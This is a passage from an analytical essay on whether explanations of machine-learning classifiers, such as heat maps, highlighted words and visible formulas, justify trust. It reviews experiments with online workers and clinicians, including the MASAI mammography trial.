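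A diagnostic program can therefore reach the market on performance data alone, while the law requires reasons mainly when an institution makes a decision about a person who may want to contest it. Huang and Grote draw a similar distinction between justifying the use of a model and contesting one of its decisions. Under the American exemption, by contrast, a doctor's ability to check the reasons replaces the regulator's check on performance.

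### Trusting a score without its reasons

The MASAI radiologists looked at every X-ray themselves. In Vandenburgh's sense of trust, which rules out checking further, they therefore did not trust Transpara's verdict on any woman. A defender of the strict reading, on which justified trust always requires knowing the features, can point this out. But the hospital did rely on Transpara's score when it dropped the second reader for more than 90% of the women. Nobody could fully state the basis for the score, and no one checked the reasons in each case. Given the trial's results on interval cancers, a hospital in southwest Sweden with the same machines, radiologists and version of Transpara now has good grounds to do the same. The strict reading implies that it does not, but it is hard to see what the hospital would still lack.

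The trials are consistent with the conditional reading, because they provide the other evidence it requires. A hospital that uses different machines, or version 2.1 of the program, has less of that evidence and more reason to find out what the scores depend on. Even then, before relying on the program, it could have two radiologists read every X-ray for a year while the program scores them in the background, and count the cancers that received low scores.

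## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's trust

The MASAI trial could not show whether the marks on the X-rays helped the radiologists, because every radiologist who used the program could see them. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to decide what counts as help, give explanations to some people, and withhold them from others.

Ideally, a person accepts a classifier's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. Let a be the share of correct answers that a person accepts, and b the share of wrong answers. If the classifier is right with probability p and there are only two classes, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, so the person's accuracy is

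pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, and a worker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. She is right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of cases, the same as if she had accepted every answer. If explanations raise the two acceptance rates to 95% and 85%, she accepts more answers, but her accuracy falls to 79%. If different explanations lead her to accept 90% of correct answers and only 30% of wrong ones, she accepts fewer answers and her accuracy rises to 86%. On a questionnaire, she would probably report more trust in the program after the first set of explanations, even though they lowered her accuracy.

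### Choosing and repairing a classifier of religious posts

The paper with the husky experiment also contains more useful evidence in favour of explanations. This evidence comes from the two classifiers of messages about atheism and Christianity. The classifier with the higher held-out accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%) was less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%).

Ribeiro and colleagues showed online workers explanations from both classifiers side by side and asked which would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six messages, with up to six important words marked for each classifier. They tested two ways of finding the important words, LIME and a simpler method, and two ways of choosing the messages, at random or to cover many features, with 100 workers for each combination. In every combination, most workers picked the better classifier, and they did best with LIME and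 messages chosen to cover many features.

In the repair experiment, ten people each listed words that the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it once for each list. Five new people then did the same for each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, even though the workers didn't know those pages existed. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and removed about 200 words when the program had chosen the messages. At least half of the workers had marked 174 of these words.

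Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that neither experiment had a group without explanations or a test of statistical significance. The missing group matters less in the experiment on choosing between classifiers, because workers who saw only the messages would have had little basis for choosing, and those who saw only the test scores would have picked the wrong classifier. In the repair experiment, however, people given a plain list of the most common words in the atheism messages might also have crossed out "Posting" and "Host", so that experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

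### Learning to predict a classifier's answers

Colin and colleagues measured whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers. Prediction differs from trusting the classifier correctly, but someone who can predict that it will mistake a husky in snow for a wolf knows when to reject its answer.

The 1,150 participants were online workers. Each saw five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times with different pictures each time. Some participants also saw heat maps, made by one of six methods, alongside the five pictures that came with answers. Others saw either no explanation or a map of whatever stood out in the picture, made without using the classifier. Nobody saw a map while predicting, and each participant was in only one condition.

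For the husky task, the researchers used the same kind of network as in 2016 and ensured that it misclassified half of the pictures. A participant who only identified the animals would therefore have predicted only half of its answers. In the second task, a network distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which differ in details such as the veins but not in overall shape. In the third, a standard network often confused red foxes with kit foxes. The table gives the share of the classifier's answers that people predicted correctly in the last round, for two of the six methods. Grad-CAM makes coarse maps from a late layer of the network, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of the picture.

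| Explanation during learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map made without the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

Over all three rounds, three of the six methods helped significantly with the huskies and three with the leaves. Only SmoothGrad helped with both, and no method helped with the foxes. The husky result is much stronger evidence than the original experiment, because the gain can't come from a second look and the map made without the classifier shows that highlighting alone was not enough.

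Colin and colleagues think the maps failed for the foxes because they show which part of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. In the husky task, snow and grass look so different that knowing the location is enough. Their finding that the maps helped less when the marked areas of the two classes looked more alike supports this explanation. But the study had only three tasks, and the fox task may have differed from the other two in some other way.

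The maps that scored best on the deletion test of faithfulness, a test that Clark and colleagues criticise, were not the most useful to people. Faithfulness could still matter, because the test may measure it poorly. A method can also correctly show what a network depends on, but in a form that people can't use.

Alqaraawi and colleagues found a smaller benefit with a network that recognised 20 kinds of object. They asked 64 people to predict whether it would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 pictures, after showing them its answers for 12 similar pictures. People earned 50 pence for each correct prediction. Those who also saw heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The maps helped people notice particular features that the network responded to, but even with the maps, their predictions were only about ten percentage points better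 than guessing. That is not accurate enough to decide when to overrule a network.

### When people can read the whole model

Heat maps may be unfaithful or hard to interpret, so their failures don't show whether people would do better if they knew exactly how a model worked. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Their model estimated the prices of flats in New York, so it wasn't a classifier. It used a simple formula that the researchers could show or hide. For example, the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom.

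Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its results. The formula used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same flats with the same estimates, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. If m is the model's price, uₘ is a person's forecast of that price, and uₐ is the person's own final estimate, then |m − uₘ| measures the error in the forecast, and |m − uₐ| measures how far the person's final estimate is from the model's.

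In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's prices. They also reported more confidence in the model than people who had the eight-feature version as a black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the two groups' own estimates were equally far from the model's, so the greater confidence had no visible effect on how closely people followed the model. On ordinary flats, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

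The last two flats were meant to expose the model's errors. One was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced both because its formula added the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. For the invented flat, people who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). For the real flat, people without a model made better estimates than people with one. Among those with a model, people who saw the formula did worse than people who didn't.

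A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model's prediction, and then revised their estimates. The weight they gave the model's advice was calculated as |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. For example, someone who moves from $800,000 to $1,000,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,200,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Seeing the simple formula instead of the complex black box made no meaningful difference to this weight. But people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd flats while making their own estimates.

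The fourth experiment tested this idea by telling some people which flats had unusual layouts. Among people who weren't told, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who didn't see it, but this difference nearly disappeared among people who were told. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the people who saw the formula probably had too much to look at and overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

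These results raise a problem for the view that knowing a classifier's features is what justifies trusting it. The people who saw the formula knew every feature and its exact weight, and there was no doubt that the formula described the model faithfully, but seeing it made them worse at spotting the model's largest errors. A defender of the view can reply that people who fail to apply a fact when it matters don't really have the knowledge that the view requires. That is fair, but an institution that gives people explanations can't assume they will apply them.

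### Clinicians with a biased model

Online workers have little at stake and no special training, so experiments on professionals are more relevant to hospitals. In a December 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge from written cases whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, according to The Hospitalist. Regulators had suggested in guidance that explanations could reduce the harm from biased models, but nobody had established that they did.

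The clinicians diagnosed about 73% of cases correctly on their own, according to the University of Michigan, where the team worked. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by over four percentage points. It also reports that a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by over 11 points without explanations and by about nine points with them. The explanations therefore prevented at most about a fifth of the drop in accuracy caused by the biased model.

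The explanations showed the biased models using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not help the clinicians recover, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour attributes this to clinicians needing to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A doctor who read "this model is relying on low bone density" might well have rejected the model's answer. A mark over part of an X-ray is harder to interpret, because the doctor has to work out that the model is responding to bone density and not to something else in the same place.

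### Why people accept wrong answers with explanations

One proposed reason that explanations can increase trust is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) cites a 1978 psychology experiment in which people were more likely to grant a request if it came with a reason, even a nonsensical one. The effect disappeared when granting the request would have inconvenienced them more. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite a similar finding from a study in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews with a program's help. Highlighted words made them trust the program's answers more, even when the experimenters had picked the words at random.

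Papenmeier and colleagues compared what people said about a classifier with what they did. They asked 327 people, 286 of whom gave usable answers, to mark 15 tweets as offensive or not, and then to mark the same tweets again with a classifier's answers beside them. The classifier was right about 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets. It came with four highlighted words that really determined its answer, with four random words, or with no explanation. With the 97% classifier, people who saw no explanation reported the most trust, 3.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.7 for both kinds of explanation. Their behaviour was different:

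| Explanation (97% classifier) | Corrected own mistake to match the classifier | Gave up a right answer to match the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 6% |
| Random words | 19% | 17% |
| Faithful words | 32% | 36% |

The percentages are shares of the occasions when each change was possible. Faithful explanations made people slightly more willing to follow the classifier when it was right, and six times as willing when it was wrong. The second effect rests on few cases, because this classifier was so accurate that each person saw only about one mistake, and each group had around 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure ambiguous and highly variable. With the 76% classifier, faithful explanations barely changed how often people followed it into error (12%, compared with 11% without explanations). Those people saw three or four mistakes in 15 tweets, which may have made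 them more careful.

People may also check only whether an explanation looks plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues unintentionally provide an example. A network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME showed that it had relied on the fretboard. They write that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier, even though the answer is wrong, because it shows that the classifier isn't behaving unreasonably. The explanation may be a sensible reason to trust the network as a whole, but it doesn't support this particular answer, because both kinds of guitar have a fretboard. Someone who only noticed that the network had relied on part of the guitar would have accepted the wrong label.

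The same habit can make people reject a good model. In another experiment that Alqaraawi and colleagues describe, a program classified the emotional tone of people's writing by adding up scores for single words. It was accurate, but its users were disappointed to see from the highlighted words that it ignored context.

It is also easy to make a misleading explanation plausible. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) report in *How do I fool you?* that experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust a bail classifier after seeing a misleading explanation that left out race and gender as after seeing the classifier's actual rules.

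Finally, people may not know enough to see that a feature is wrong. Almost anyone can tell that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but few could say whether a network should use a leaf's veins or its edge. A doctor who knows that bone density is irrelevant may still not know how to read a heat map. Someone judging a classifier from its explanations therefore needs to know both the subject and what the explanation method can show.

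### When an explanation justifies less checking

While these experiments concern what people do with explanations, Ferrario and Loi's *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022) concerns what people would be justified in doing. They start from the idea that to trust something is to rely on it with little or no checking. A patient who counts every pill in the bottle relies on her pharmacist but doesn't trust him much. On this account, explanations properly increase trust in a program only if they justify the belief that it is reliable and that belief leads people to monitor it less.

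On this account, two doctors can behave alike and both trust a program, though only one has justified trust. She no longer checks every answer because she has used the program for years, knows its typical errors and has discussed it at length with the engineers. The other doesn't check because he likes the screen design and his colleagues speak well of it. A careful third doctor might believe that the program is reliable and still check its answers, because he knows it sometimes makes obvious mistakes.

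Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can justify a doctor in checking a program less. Tests establish how reliable a program is without relying on explanations. If an opaque program had succeeded on many more cases, of many more kinds, than an explainable one, it would be a mistake to monitor the opaque program more closely. A doctor who studies an explanation to decide whether an answer is right is also monitoring the program, so if the explanation is useful to her, it is because she is checking more.

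But a patient usually has to trust a doctor and a program together. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a program about a skin lesion. The program is on average more accurate than doctors of her experience, so she hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the pixels that most influenced the program's answer lie far from the lesion, and she follows her own judgment. Such explanations may make the pair more reliable without changing the program. Suppose the program is right about 900 of 1,000 lesions. If explanations help her correct 40 of its 100 mistakes, and mislead her into overruling 10 of its right answers, the pair is right 930 times. Because she doesn't trust the program completely, her patients would then have a reason to seek fewer second opinions.

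Ferrario and Loi consider the objection that a patient might reasonably trust a program more after learning that its developers had used explanations to find and fix its errors. They reply that the developers would still have to test the repaired program, and that the test results would justify the trust. This reply works only if the tests cover the way people will use the program. No ethical test could have done this in the asthma case, and doctors had to see the rule to recognise the danger. But seeing the rule gave them a reason to trust the model less, which fits the view that explanations are mainly useful for finding reasons to doubt a model.

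Ferrario and Loi also suggest that explanations can be a sign that a doctor and a program work well together, since patients will rarely see statistics on that doctor's results with that program. Jabbour's experiment counts against this, because her clinicians' accuracy fell by about nine points even when they had explanations that pointed to the flaw. Ferrario and Loi claim only that their argument is plausible in advance of evidence, and they call for experiments that measure how accurate such pairs are. Until someone has measured this for a given program and explanation method, a patient who learns that her doctor can see explanations learns little about whether to trust the diagnosis.

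### Where explanations have helped

The mixed results partly reflect differences in the tasks. The workers who judged the newsgroup classifiers had to choose the better of two, and they could take their time over a handful of messages. The clinicians had to make decisions about one patient after another and notice, without being prompted, when a tool that generally looked helpful had made a mistake. People find a model's flaws more easily when they are asked to evaluate it than when they are busy with other work.

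The kind of flaw seems to matter even more. People made good use of explanations that pointed to snow or the word "Posting", which are easy to see and name and plainly irrelevant. The marked parts of the foxes were presumably relevant, but the maps couldn't show what mattered about them. The price formula used only relevant features but went wrong on a combination of them, many bathrooms with one bedroom, which a list of features and weights doesn't highlight. The kinds of explanation used in these experiments are therefore better suited to exposing a shortcut than to showing when a model with sensible features will be wrong.

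Expertise helps if it is the right kind. The newsgroup workers didn't need to know machine learning, because the explanations were ordinary words and the workers knew enough about religion to judge them. The clinicians' medical training was not enough to protect them from the biased model. None of these studies compared people who were expert at reading explanations with otherwise similar people who weren't, on the same task, so they can't show how much training in explanation methods would help.

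All of these experiments tested highlighted words, heat maps or visible formulas, mostly with older models. Language models produce explanations in fluent sentences, which are easier to read and may also be more persuasive. Hong and Roth found that people who read such explanations were more confident, but the extra confidence is a benefit only where the readers' predictions have improved to match.

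The price experiments suggest two easy precautions for the northern shelter. The staff could identify each animal themselves before seeing the program's answer, and the screen could display a warning about unusual cases, such as an animal with a husky's face standing in snow. If someone has already established that the program relies on snow, a written warning to ignore its answers on snowy days would probably help more than a heat map on every photograph, because the staff would not have to rediscover the flaw each time.
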